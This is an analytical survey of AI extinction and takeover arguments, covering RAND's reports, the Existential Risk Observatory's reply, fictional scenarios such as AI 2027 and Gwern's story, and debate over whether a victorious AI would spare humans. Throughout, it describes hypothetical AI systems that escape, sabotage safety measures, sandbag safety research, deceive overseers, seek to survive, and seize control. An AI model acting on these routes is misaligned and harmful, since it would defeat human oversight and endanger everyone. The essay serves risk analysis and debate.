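2. **Control over physical systems.** These might be weapons, laboratories or chemical plants. People can watch for AI gaining access to them.
3. **The ability to persuade and deceive.** An AI would need human help at first and would have to hide what the help was for. Deception in safety tests would be an early sign of this.
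4. **The ability to survive without people.** Machines would have to run the power supply and repair one another, so capable robots in large numbers would be a sign to watch for.

Vermeer says that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems that scheme and deceive. But Axios reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Robots could quickly change that. Another RAND paper warns that there may be millions of them "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

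The first requirement, an intent to cause extinction, is the most doubtful. RAND concluded that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless someone intended it. For the gases, its reason was that making enough would require hiding the work from human observers. That reason applies only while people can still intervene. ÓhÉigeartaigh described an AI that changes the Earth's environment for its own purposes without caring who survives, and Critch described firms that use up the oxygen. Either could happen without an AI that wants people dead, but only if people had lost the power to stop it.

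Vermeer ends his article by saying that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone, though this would be immensely hard to do. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would make people safer even if AI never threatened them.

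### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns about such dangers, replied a month after the report appeared. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes two main objections. The first is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three means, and could not reliably predict the choices of something far more intelligent than its own researchers. The second, more important one is that RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, when an AI could first take power and kill them later.

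Taking power requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate the media or hire people with stolen money. Once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

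The Observatory did find parts of the report useful. It agreed with RAND's focus on what AI could do, and noted that the report treated two of the three nuclear routes (deception and unauthorised control) as serious risks. RAND had ruled out extinction in those cases because it thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause it, but the Observatory did not find this very reassuring.

Some readers on the forum LessWrong were unconvinced by the Observatory's reply. One said it "could have done with a concrete example". Another wrote that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so the obvious way to refute RAND was to name a strategy that would work. This second reader accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied only the killing, and did not see how losing control would make nuclear weapons any deadlier. But the reader agreed with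 the Observatory on robots, and thought existing machines might already be good enough for some of the tasks RAND considered out of reach.

Someone defending the article replied that whoever controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest, as has happened in many genocides. An AI that stayed in control would also not need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plan.

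### Does the reply answer RAND?

The reply removes several of RAND's obstacles. Isolated communities could outlast an epidemic, but they would have much less chance against an AI that could search for them for decades. An AI that nobody could stop would not have to hide its chemical plants, and it could keep people working in power stations until it had built machines to replace them. Being in control would also give the AI time to build more warheads or use something else, though it would not make each warhead deadlier.

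The hardest step in the Observatory's scenario is gaining and keeping control of every country, rather than reaching the last survivors, as it was for RAND. The evidence that an AI could do this is weaker than RAND's evidence about warheads and ash. The Observatory accepts that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

Rotterdam is a weak guide to what would happen. The figure of 0.01% leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting before the surrender. Most Dutch people also had reason to expect to survive an occupation, while people who believed that surrender meant death would have much less reason to give up. Finally, armies from outside freed the country within five years, and an AI would have to defeat or deceive every group that might attempt a similar rescue.

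Allowing unlimited time also weakens the claim. Humanity may well die out within billions of years whatever happens with AI, so a pathway that needs that long has little bearing on the danger this century. Several decades would be enough to search for survivors or build factories, and that limit would make the claim much easier to test. During those decades, people might find a weakness in the system, or its aims might change.

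The two accounts work better together. RAND describes ways of killing people that the Observatory left out, and the Observatory explains how an AI might use them without having to hide or hurry. The combined pathway would begin with a takeover, continue while machines replaced the people who maintained them, and end with an uninhabitable planet or a long search for survivors. It still lacks an explanation of how the AI would take control and why it would want, or be willing, to let everyone die.

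### Could people take back control?

The reply also assumes that people who lost control would not regain it. RAND's later work gives this assumption some support. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened people on a catastrophic scale.

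| Measure | How it might work | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics on which the AI runs | Buildings shield many machines, power grids fail, and other countries may think they are under attack |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies of the AI can no longer spread or coordinate | The network has many alternative routes, and essential services depend on it |
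| Releasing another AI to hunt it | The second system finds and disables the first | The technology is speculative, and people might lose control of the second system too |

Vermeer calculated that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take about 150 explosions. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, the attack could hurt people more than it hurt the AI. He concluded that none of the three measures was likely to be reliable, so preventing such an emergency was of the utmost importance.

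RAND has also studied how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response.

In his paper, Vermeer assumed that the AI had already spread, or was about to, and did not show that it could reach that position. He also left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would be most useful before the AI had spread.

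## How much do the published takeover scenarios explain?

RAND studied how an AI might kill everyone, and the Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI could take control first, but neither explained how an AI would take control. Several writers have tried to explain this through stories. A story has to give some cause for each event, so it is a natural place to look for the explanation Cristianini wanted. But readers caught up in a plot can miss gaps in it. They may accept "drones killed the survivors" without asking how the drones found them.

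### Four stories

The oldest of the four is *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. An AI system in training reads about a fictional evil AI named Clippy, suspects that it is Clippy, and realises that it could give itself enormous rewards by seizing the computers that assign them. It escapes through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power and breaks into about a billion devices. Within about a week it has trained a much more capable successor and wrecked a government supercomputer that detected it. The successor plans to use swarms of microscopic machines against people, and nuclear missiles launch around the world.

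The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to the US government, runs a huge programme of robot factories and makes a secret deal with the leading Chinese AI. In mid-2030, the system that results from the deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way, and drones kill the rest.

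*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes an AI called U3 that secretly gains control of its makers' computers and sabotages their safety measures. It spreads to rival countries, uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, and then releases engineered diseases. It expands from hidden industrial bases with the help of humans until it outgrows what is left of the world's governments. It confines the few survivors to places it manages.

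The fourth story comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the story, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model, Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Sable goes on to kill off humanity with an engineered form of cancer and targets AI researchers first.

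The table applies the checklist to all four.

| Question | Gwern | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | A system in training identifies with a fictional evil AI | Training rewards success more reliably than honesty | An AI secretly takes over its makers' computers | A company trains a new reasoning model |
| By what means do people die? | Microscopic machines and nuclear missiles | Biological weapons, then drones | War, then engineered diseases | An engineered disease that causes cancer |
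| How does it reach everyone? | The machines copy themselves and spread | Infection starts in major cities, and drones pursue those who escape it | The diseases spread quickly | The disease causes a global pandemic |
| Why do people fail to stop it? | It moves within days, while officials double-check a warning | They fear losing to China and come to trust the AI | False intelligence sets them fighting one another | It attacks AI researchers first |
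| Why does no group survive and recover? | The machines consume what they reach and keep multiplying | Drones find people in bunkers and submarines | A few people do survive, in confinement | Later waves of disease may reach those whom the first one missed |
| Over what period? | About a week to overwhelm human defences | Under three years from the committee's vote | About two years | Set in the near future |
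| What could be observed? | Odd market movements and hacked devices | Failed safety checks and a leaked memo | Sabotaged safety measures | Little, because Sable does not reason in words |

### How the machines gain power

*AI 2027* gives the most reasons for its early steps. The trainers of Agent-4, an AI in the scenario, can check whether it has completed a task, but outside a few areas they can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. They therefore reward both, and Agent-4 learns to care about succeeding and to treat rules as an annoyance. The writers admit that there is no consensus on what goals advanced AI would have, and they call this account one hypothesis among several.

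They also explain why nobody stops it. Agent-4 performs better on some safety research when its overseers add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been holding back on purpose. Other tests show it thinking about deception and takeover. But each result has an innocent explanation, those tests have raised false alarms before, and a pause might give China the lead. The committee decides not to pause, a mistake that real people could make.

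After that, the AI needs surprisingly little persuasive power. It lobbies, gives excellent advice, and supplies evidence for what officials already want to believe. The writers deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. This makes the scenario easier to accept, and it fits the modest effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

In Gwern's scenario, people fail to respond mainly because the AI acts too quickly. The government supercomputer detects the threat and recommends shutting everything down, but its operators have no authority to do so, and they are still checking for a false alarm when the escaped AI attacks. The AI hurries because it cannot tell whether anyone has noticed its escape, and waiting might give its pursuers time to destroy the only copy.

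The AI in the race ending, by contrast, has reason to wait. People trust it, so an early revolt would risk everything for little benefit. A footnote in *AI 2027* explains that if the AI settled space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it hopes to gain. The warning signs would therefore differ between the two stories. People might have days to notice stolen money and hacked machines if an escaped AI hurried. They might have years if a trusted AI waited, but the main sign would be that officials were giving a very helpful system more and more authority.

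Sable's story depends on abilities that current systems may not have. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how AI in Context changed the plot for its 40-minute video. In the book, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, and has other abilities that the most powerful models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years. The video stays closer to existing systems and leaves out some of the book's complications, including the several waves of the pandemic.

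### How the last people die

*AI 2027* devotes much more space to how AI gains power than to how the last people die. It follows committee meetings, spies and factory construction month by month, then covers the killing of all of humanity in two sentences totalling fewer than 60 words. Those sentences mention people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, and state that drones will deal with them.

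Some of the missing explanation appears earlier in the race ending. By 2030 the AI has no rival, controls the armed forces and has filled large areas of land and sea with its machines. A footnote about the arms race lists undersea drones that can find and follow nuclear submarines. In RAND's scenario, the AI had to pursue isolated groups of people while the collapse of human society cut off its power supply. The AI in the race ending has already built an economy that runs without people.

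A rough calculation, which is not in *AI 2027*, can test whether its robots could search the world. In the story, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the writers estimate that a robot economy could double in about a year. If output doubled at that pace for the next 18 months, the factories would produce:

1 million × (12 ÷ ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) = about 32 million robots

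That is roughly one for every five square kilometres of land. The number of survivors would depend on how many people the disease killed.

| Share of people killed by disease | Survivors | Robots per survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | 4 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 38 |

With this many robots and no deadline, a search of the whole planet is believable, even though most of the robots would have other work and one could be within a few kilometres of a family in a rainforest without finding it. Anyone who accepts the rest of the story has little reason to reject its final sentence.

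The last step therefore depends on the growth of the robot economy, and the evidence for that growth is thin. The writers note that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory does not make its own steel, computer chips or machine tools, and cars cannot build another factory. The writers also note that some plants and insects double in weeks, which shows that fast copying is physically possible but not that robots could do it by 2030. They call the whole question hard to predict.

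The other stories give fewer reasons at this stage. Gwern considers a single tiny machine that can take apart any molecule physically impossible, so he proposes a cooperating swarm loosely modelled on living cells. That makes the weapon slightly more credible, but nobody has built anything like it. In the book's story, repeated waves of disease could catch people who escaped the first, though a community that admitted no outsiders might avoid them all.

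Clymer's story describes a complete AI takeover, with war and engineered disease, that leaves some people alive. Whether the survivors have descendants is up to the AI. They have lost control for good, so the outcome is an existential catastrophe, but it is not extinction.

The story in *AI 2027* ends in extinction as most people understand the word, even though robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies for possible revival. According to a footnote, the scans arguably mean that only a few people "actually died", but a stored scan is not a living human being.

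### Would defenders have AI too?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in detail to the race ending's biological attack. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he called it "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes". He thought the story gave extraordinary new powers to the attacker and almost none to the people under attack. He accepted that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to introduce quickly today. But he argued that defences should have advanced too, because *AI 2027* is set in a world whose technology has advanced enormously in four years.

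The story partly supports this. By 2029 its characters have cures for most diseases, yet a biological attack kills almost everyone a year later. One might expect a society with such good medicine to be better protected.

Buterin suggested giving individuals AI systems that are loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending people never learn how to make AI loyal. In the story, the same AI that plans the attack also advises the governments and runs the factories, so it could make sure that nobody prepared for the disease used in the attack.

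This answers Buterin if every powerful AI is disloyal and they all cooperate. The story assumes this by having the American and Chinese systems, whose aims differ, agree to work together against people. The attack would have been much harder if one of them had exposed the other, or if people had kept a less advanced system they could trust. People could also get some protection without AI, such as from sealed shelters with their own food and filtered air. But in the story, they have little reason to build them because life has never been better.

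### Sorting the futures by who means to kill

Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who ask "But how?" when warned of extinction. Critch also wrote the earlier story about automated firms that use up the world's oxygen, and Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Their paper defines an omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and sorts such events by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, who.

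Critch and Tsimerman classify an omnicide as unintentional if nobody intended to kill anyone. Otherwise, they classify it by whether the intent lay with a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI. An event that fits several categories belongs to the first that fits. The killer need not have wanted everybody dead. They borrow a legal principle under which someone who sets out to murder one person is also guilty of murder if others die, so a war that accidentally kills nearly everyone counts as intentional.

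They illustrate each category with a story.

| Who meant to kill? | What happens | Who is left? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, outnumber human voters and cover farmland with solar panels | Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects |
| States | Automated border defences set off a chain of attacks that becomes a world war | Almost everyone dies |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one releases a deadly disease | Most people die, but the company's staff have a vaccine |
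| Individuals | Small groups practise an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | Most or all people die |
| AI | Two AI systems win a war, keep the survivors happy, then use them as raw material | Nobody |

Only the AI story clearly ends in extinction. In the introduction to the first story, all humans will die, but in the story itself only "most remaining humans" do. These endings satisfy Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide, which allows for a few survivors, but 1% of humanity is 83 million people. Rodriguez expected the species to survive even if far fewer people were left. If the vaccine works, the staff of a large robotics company might be enough to repopulate the Earth.

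The AI story is also the most detailed. By custom, the most capable systems may affect only people who have consented, so companies run them in closed facilities and employ humans to carry out their instructions. Simpler systems work freely in public because people assume they have no goals. By imitating humans, one of these, which runs a social media service, has acquired a desire to survive. It bribes and frightens an employee into copying a more capable system for it. The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A substantial minority of people side with them, and together they win a global war. Many quiet years might follow, because the AI systems kill the survivors only after building an economy that needs no human workers.

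This gives a reason for the delay and for why people could no longer resist. But the war that puts the AI systems in power takes up only a few sentences. Critch and Tsimerman attribute the winning side's victory to help from the two AI systems, but they don't describe how it defeats the rest of the world's armies.

The other stories have different gaps. In the story about states, drones keep fighting after their owners die, but it's unclear why weapons built to defend borders would kill civilians everywhere. In the story about individuals, practice in a simulated world removes the flaws from the plan, but the plan is never described, which is close to just saying that the attackers found a way.

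### Does a taxonomy answer "how?"

Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy sorts omnicides into five "pathways" according to who was responsible, but it leaves out the chain of causes. It covers every possible omnicide because any event either involved an intent to kill or did not, and this would be true even if all of the events were impossible. An asteroid strike would fit under the unintentional heading just as well as an AI disaster would. A reader has to look to the stories for the chain of causes.

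The taxonomy is still useful for prevention. If developers learned to make AI obey its owners perfectly, that would greatly reduce the danger of an AI deciding to kill people. But states, companies and terrorists could still order obedient systems to do it, and competing industries could still cause damage that nobody intended. Disproving one story also deals with only one category, and Critch and Tsimerman stress that people must prevent all five to survive.

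The taxonomy deliberately leaves out extinction that happens because people stop having children, without anyone being killed. The reason given is that this would be slower and therefore less urgent, and the paper includes an apology in case the omission was a mistake. The taxonomy therefore covers every way people might be killed, but does not cover all forms of extinction.

### Forecast, illustration or proof?

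The writers make different claims for their stories. Gwern presented his as fiction that might "stretch your imagination", although he based it on published research. Clymer offers his as a plausible scenario for the near future. Critch and Tsimerman describe possibilities that people can still avoid.

*AI 2027* is the most ambitious of the published scenarios. Its writers called it their best guess and said they aimed for "predictive accuracy". They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each point. One of them had correctly predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs in a similar scenario written in August 2021.

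That record is good evidence that the writer can forecast the AI industry, but much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. The team itself considered its forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and compared guessing the later strategy of its fictional AI to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. They were therefore least confident about the part of the story where everyone dies. They continued the story anyway because they thought the project would lose much of its value if it ended with an abstract claim that the AI would find some way to win. Cristianini had asked the signatories to be concrete in the same way.

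Yudkowsky and Soares tell their story in a part of the book called "One Extinction Scenario", which implies that there are others. Their main claim is much stronger than the story. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes their view that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. A LessWrong *Book Review* stresses that they mean "everyone dies" literally, if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The reviewer agrees but would add "probably". The story can't show that extinction is probable, let alone certain, so they have to establish that with their separate argument about what an AI would want.

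None of the stories proves that extinction is possible, either. A consistent plot shows only that people can imagine the events without contradiction. Proving them possible would require showing that each step could happen, including robot factories that double every year and weapons that nobody has made.

Critics have made related complaints. A 2025 column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, described *AI 2027* as essentially well-researched science fiction. The Spectator found the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book urgent but poorly developed. The responses listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* include "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

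That title fairly describes some of the endings, since nobody can check a prediction of extinction afterwards. It is less fair to the early parts of *AI 2027*, which contain dated predictions about computing power, revenue and the speed of AI research. Readers will have a reason to doubt the later steps if those predictions turn out wrong, and can find them somewhat more credible if the predictions turn out right. But a correct forecast of a company's revenue would not show whether drones could find everyone.

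### From prediction to plan

The *AI 2027* team have since changed their dates. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a further update that moved fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, but gave no new date for the end of humanity. Kokotajlo explained that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the story.

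If training produces deceptive AI, and governments then hand it their armies and factories, the mechanism works as well in 2037 as in 2030. But a delay of several years gives people more time to notice and correct the problem, and the race ending depends on them having very little time. In that scenario, Agent-4's overseers had only a few weeks to decide what to do about the AI.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". The document runs to 90 pages (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discusses how the two countries might reach such an agreement and what is likely to happen if they don't.

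One reader of the announcement admired the plan's detail but doubted its political assumptions. It seemed to rely on political leaders seeing AI much as safety researchers do by 2028, and it left out the chance that the US government would take over the AI companies. The race ending has a similar weakness, because its long chain of events also depends on what a few officials decide.

The plan targets an early step in the race ending. OpenBrain's committee keeps Agent-4 running mainly because a Chinese company is two months behind, and an agreement that both sides could verify would remove that reason.

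## Would an AI that had taken control kill everyone?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people after it has taken control, when they can no longer do much to stop it. The Existential Risk Observatory likewise argued that an AI in control would have all the time it needed. An AI with the time and means to kill everyone would still need a reason to do it.

Nate Soares told Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that if anyone builds a superintelligence, the most likely outcome is "literally everybody on the planet dying". Some researchers who are very worried about AI takeover disagree with him about what would happen afterward. One is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2023 he thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people, which is a much weaker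 claim than that they would kill everyone.

### Aims that nobody chose

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal site Lawfare, sets out their argument, which starts from the way developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. A system trained to succeed comes to act as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.

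However, training does not settle an AI's aims. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans crave ice cream and crisps, which do little for either. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire aims that lead to helpful behaviour during training but quite different behaviour afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue "strange alien purposes" and to see little use in keeping people around. In the book's story, the AI eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

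Kraus finds the comparison with evolution weak because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. He considers it unsettled how hard it is to give AI the aims its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. None of these questions is directly about what an AI would do with the people it had defeated, but the first is relevant because developers who partly succeeded in giving an AI the intended aims might produce one that seizes power and still gives people's survival some weight.

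### Three reasons, and what each requires

An AI in control might kill people, or let them die, for three main reasons. Each depends on different aims and a different situation.

| Why people die | What the AI must want | What its situation must be |
|---|---|---|
| They are in the way of its use of land, energy and matter | Something that more resources keep helping with, and nothing that gives weight to people's survival | It holds nearly all power, and its industry runs without people |
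| They could resist or build a rival AI | To keep its power for a long time | It can kill people more easily than it can watch or disarm them |
| They die in the fighting | Power, for whatever purpose | People or other AI systems can still fight back |

An AI might also want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounted to killing them, because its training had made humans a focus of its aims. Ryan Greenblatt raises this possibility in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) but thinks it unlikely.

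Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI would kill people through its use of resources, though he considers only an AI that is completely indifferent to them. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The AI could also burn plants and animals for energy, and if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. The sun's much greater energy would not make the AI leave the Earth alone, because it could use both.

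An AI would have little reason to kill living things for their energy, by Soares's own figures. He recalled, without checking, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground releases about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it, and the AI could collect that energy only once. Christiano, in a reply, thought it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate as a by-product. The earlier calculation about waste heat shows one way this could happen.

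Greenblatt accepts this part of the argument. He thinks that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. That expansion would also kill people on remote islands. But he disputes that the AI would have no such reason.

The argument about rivals is weaker when applied to people on remote islands. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring everyone and stopping every attempt. But only people with advanced chips and a lot of electricity could build a rival. An AI could remove that danger by destroying chip factories and data centres, and killing subsistence farmers would make it almost no safer.

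The AI could also keep watch over people. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post argued that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to below one in a billion. If so, fear of rivals is a strong motive for killing people when an AI has only just gained the upper hand, but becomes a weak one once the AI is secure.

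### How many would die in the fighting?

In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader thought that killing people to make a takeover easier was by far the most likely route to extinction. The reader argued that an AI only a little more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AI systems. Once there were enough robots to replace human workers, killing people with an engineered virus would simplify the rest of its plan. Unlike most people who stage coups, the AI would not need a population to rule over.

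Greenblatt replied that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI might have similar reasons for restraint. Mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could slowly gain power. His example was the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which killing people hardly improves the AI's chances of success, even at the end. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would help an AI much more than killing 30%.

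An AI could most easily spare people if it became overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight, but Greenblatt and others who expect many people to survive tend to think such a sudden jump is unlikely. If the AI gained power more slowly, people would be better able to fight back, which would give it more reason to kill them.

Another reader suggested that an AI could take over by tricking governments into a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill fewer than 25% of people, far below the 5 billion or more deaths that Xia and colleagues estimated, but he noted that the effects of a nuclear winter during rapid AI progress are unclear. By either estimate, many people would survive the war itself. An AI that fights only to win can stop when resistance stops, so the fighting would not lead to extinction unless the AI had another reason to continue.

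### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano complained that Soares had not said how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that the gain would be between a trillionth and a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. He thought that sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable while industry expanded, and he put the delay at "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt similarly expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year. He estimates that AI systems would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.

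These fractions are so small because both men imagine an AI that goes on to settle other galaxies. A rough calculation, which is not in either man's text, shows how this works. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today would be out of reach if it left next year. Even at close to the speed of light, it could only get to galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space lost in a year is about:

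3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 in 5.5 billion

If about 20 billion large galaxies are within reach, a year's delay puts three or four of them out of reach, and a month's delay puts about a third of one out of reach.

Christiano compared the share of resources an AI would need to keep people alive, about a trillionth, with what people already spend. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods that others worship. An AI that cared about people even a millionth as much as about everything else would have more than enough reason to keep them alive.

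People might survive an AI takeover but lose the Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might put them in shelters and then boil the oceans. Protecting the planet as well would take more of the AI's resources, though he thinks probably still less than a billionth of them. People in shelters would have permanently lost control of their future, but humanity would not be extinct.

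Greenblatt lists three situations in which a slight concern for people would not save them.

- The AI is impatient, so that losing even a month matters a great deal to it.
- Several AI systems are racing one another, and any that stops to protect people falls behind.
- The AI never gets round to it, just as human organisations rarely attend to their very smallest priorities.

Christiano thought that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely reason would be a conflict between powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days would barely change the total resources available, but it could decide which AI gets most of them. An AI at war might therefore use up everything people need, even if it would have spared them in peacetime. Soares does not expect long conflicts between AIs, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, Christiano's most likely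 cause of extinction would not apply, and Soares's own case for extinction would depend more on the AI's indifference.

### Would a slight concern for people be enough?

The two sides mainly disagree about whether an AI with the wrong aims would still give slight weight to the survival of people already alive, and whether it would act accordingly when it had other uses for the resources.

Christiano thinks an AI that had taken control would quite likely care a little about humans. Aims form in messy ways, and the AI will have dealt with humans throughout its training, so he sees many ways it could come to care. He said he could see the chance that an AI cares a bit about people being as low as 50%, but not 10%. The AI could also acquire a slight wish for humans to die. Sparing them would take so few resources that a tiny preference either way could outweigh what the AI would gain by killing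 them.

Soares answered that he had written only about an AI that does not care about humans at all, and had not tried to settle how likely such an AI is. But he believes that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right aims. He also thinks that an AI might well care about something resembling humans and still replace us. People who protect a landscape often alter it to suit their tastes, and an AI might likewise prefer an improved imitation of humanity to the real thing. One of Greenblatt's readers similarly pointed out that someone who wants a pet may be satisfied with a plush toy.

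Another reader questioned whether an AI with a slight concern for humans would give them a small share of its resources. If peaches and apples sell for the same price, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if an AI compares sparing the Earth with what it could have instead, such as a third of a galaxy, with tens of billions of stars, it may never choose to spare the Earth.

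Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of what it has, however rich it becomes. Humans often behave this way. He thinks even people who try to do the most good overall would refuse to kill everyone on Earth for another galaxy, because they respect what existing people want. His critics answered that humans are only one example of an intelligent mind, and that nobody has explained why an AI would develop this particular kind of respect.

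Sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, so a small concern of the right kind would be enough to make it do so, but this doesn't show that an AI would have that concern. The opposing argument has a similar gap. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect that training will produce some unintended aims, but an AI with such aims could still give people some weight. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so the evidence cannot yet settle the question.

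### Bargains and human labour

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if it benefited from doing so. After a takeover, people would have little to offer that it could not take. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could use the matter in a human body to build a better trading partner.

Greenblatt considers trade with other parties a more likely reason for an AI to spare people. The AI might meet aliens who would offer it something in exchange for living humans, or it might engage in "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other will act. He attributes an AI's likely motivation to spare people roughly 60% to these kinds of trade and 40% to its own concern for them.

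This is a weak basis for confidence, since nobody has found aliens or seen such a trade. Some buyers might also prefer frozen humans or stored brain scans to living people, and Soares finds it plausible that an AI would keep scans to sell. Greenblatt replied that storage would save little time, because rounding people up for scanning would take about as long as moving them into shelters.

An AI might also spare people because it needed workers. Vermeer found that an AI without enough robots would need people to run its power stations, and Greenblatt notes that sparing people might help it keep human allies for a while. This protection would last only until machines could do the work. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. Needing workers would delay the AI's decision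 about whether to keep people alive, and people might regain control during the delay.

### The estimates

In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for AI takeover and mass death. The estimate for mass death covers only deaths within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die | 20% |
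| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future in some way | 46% |

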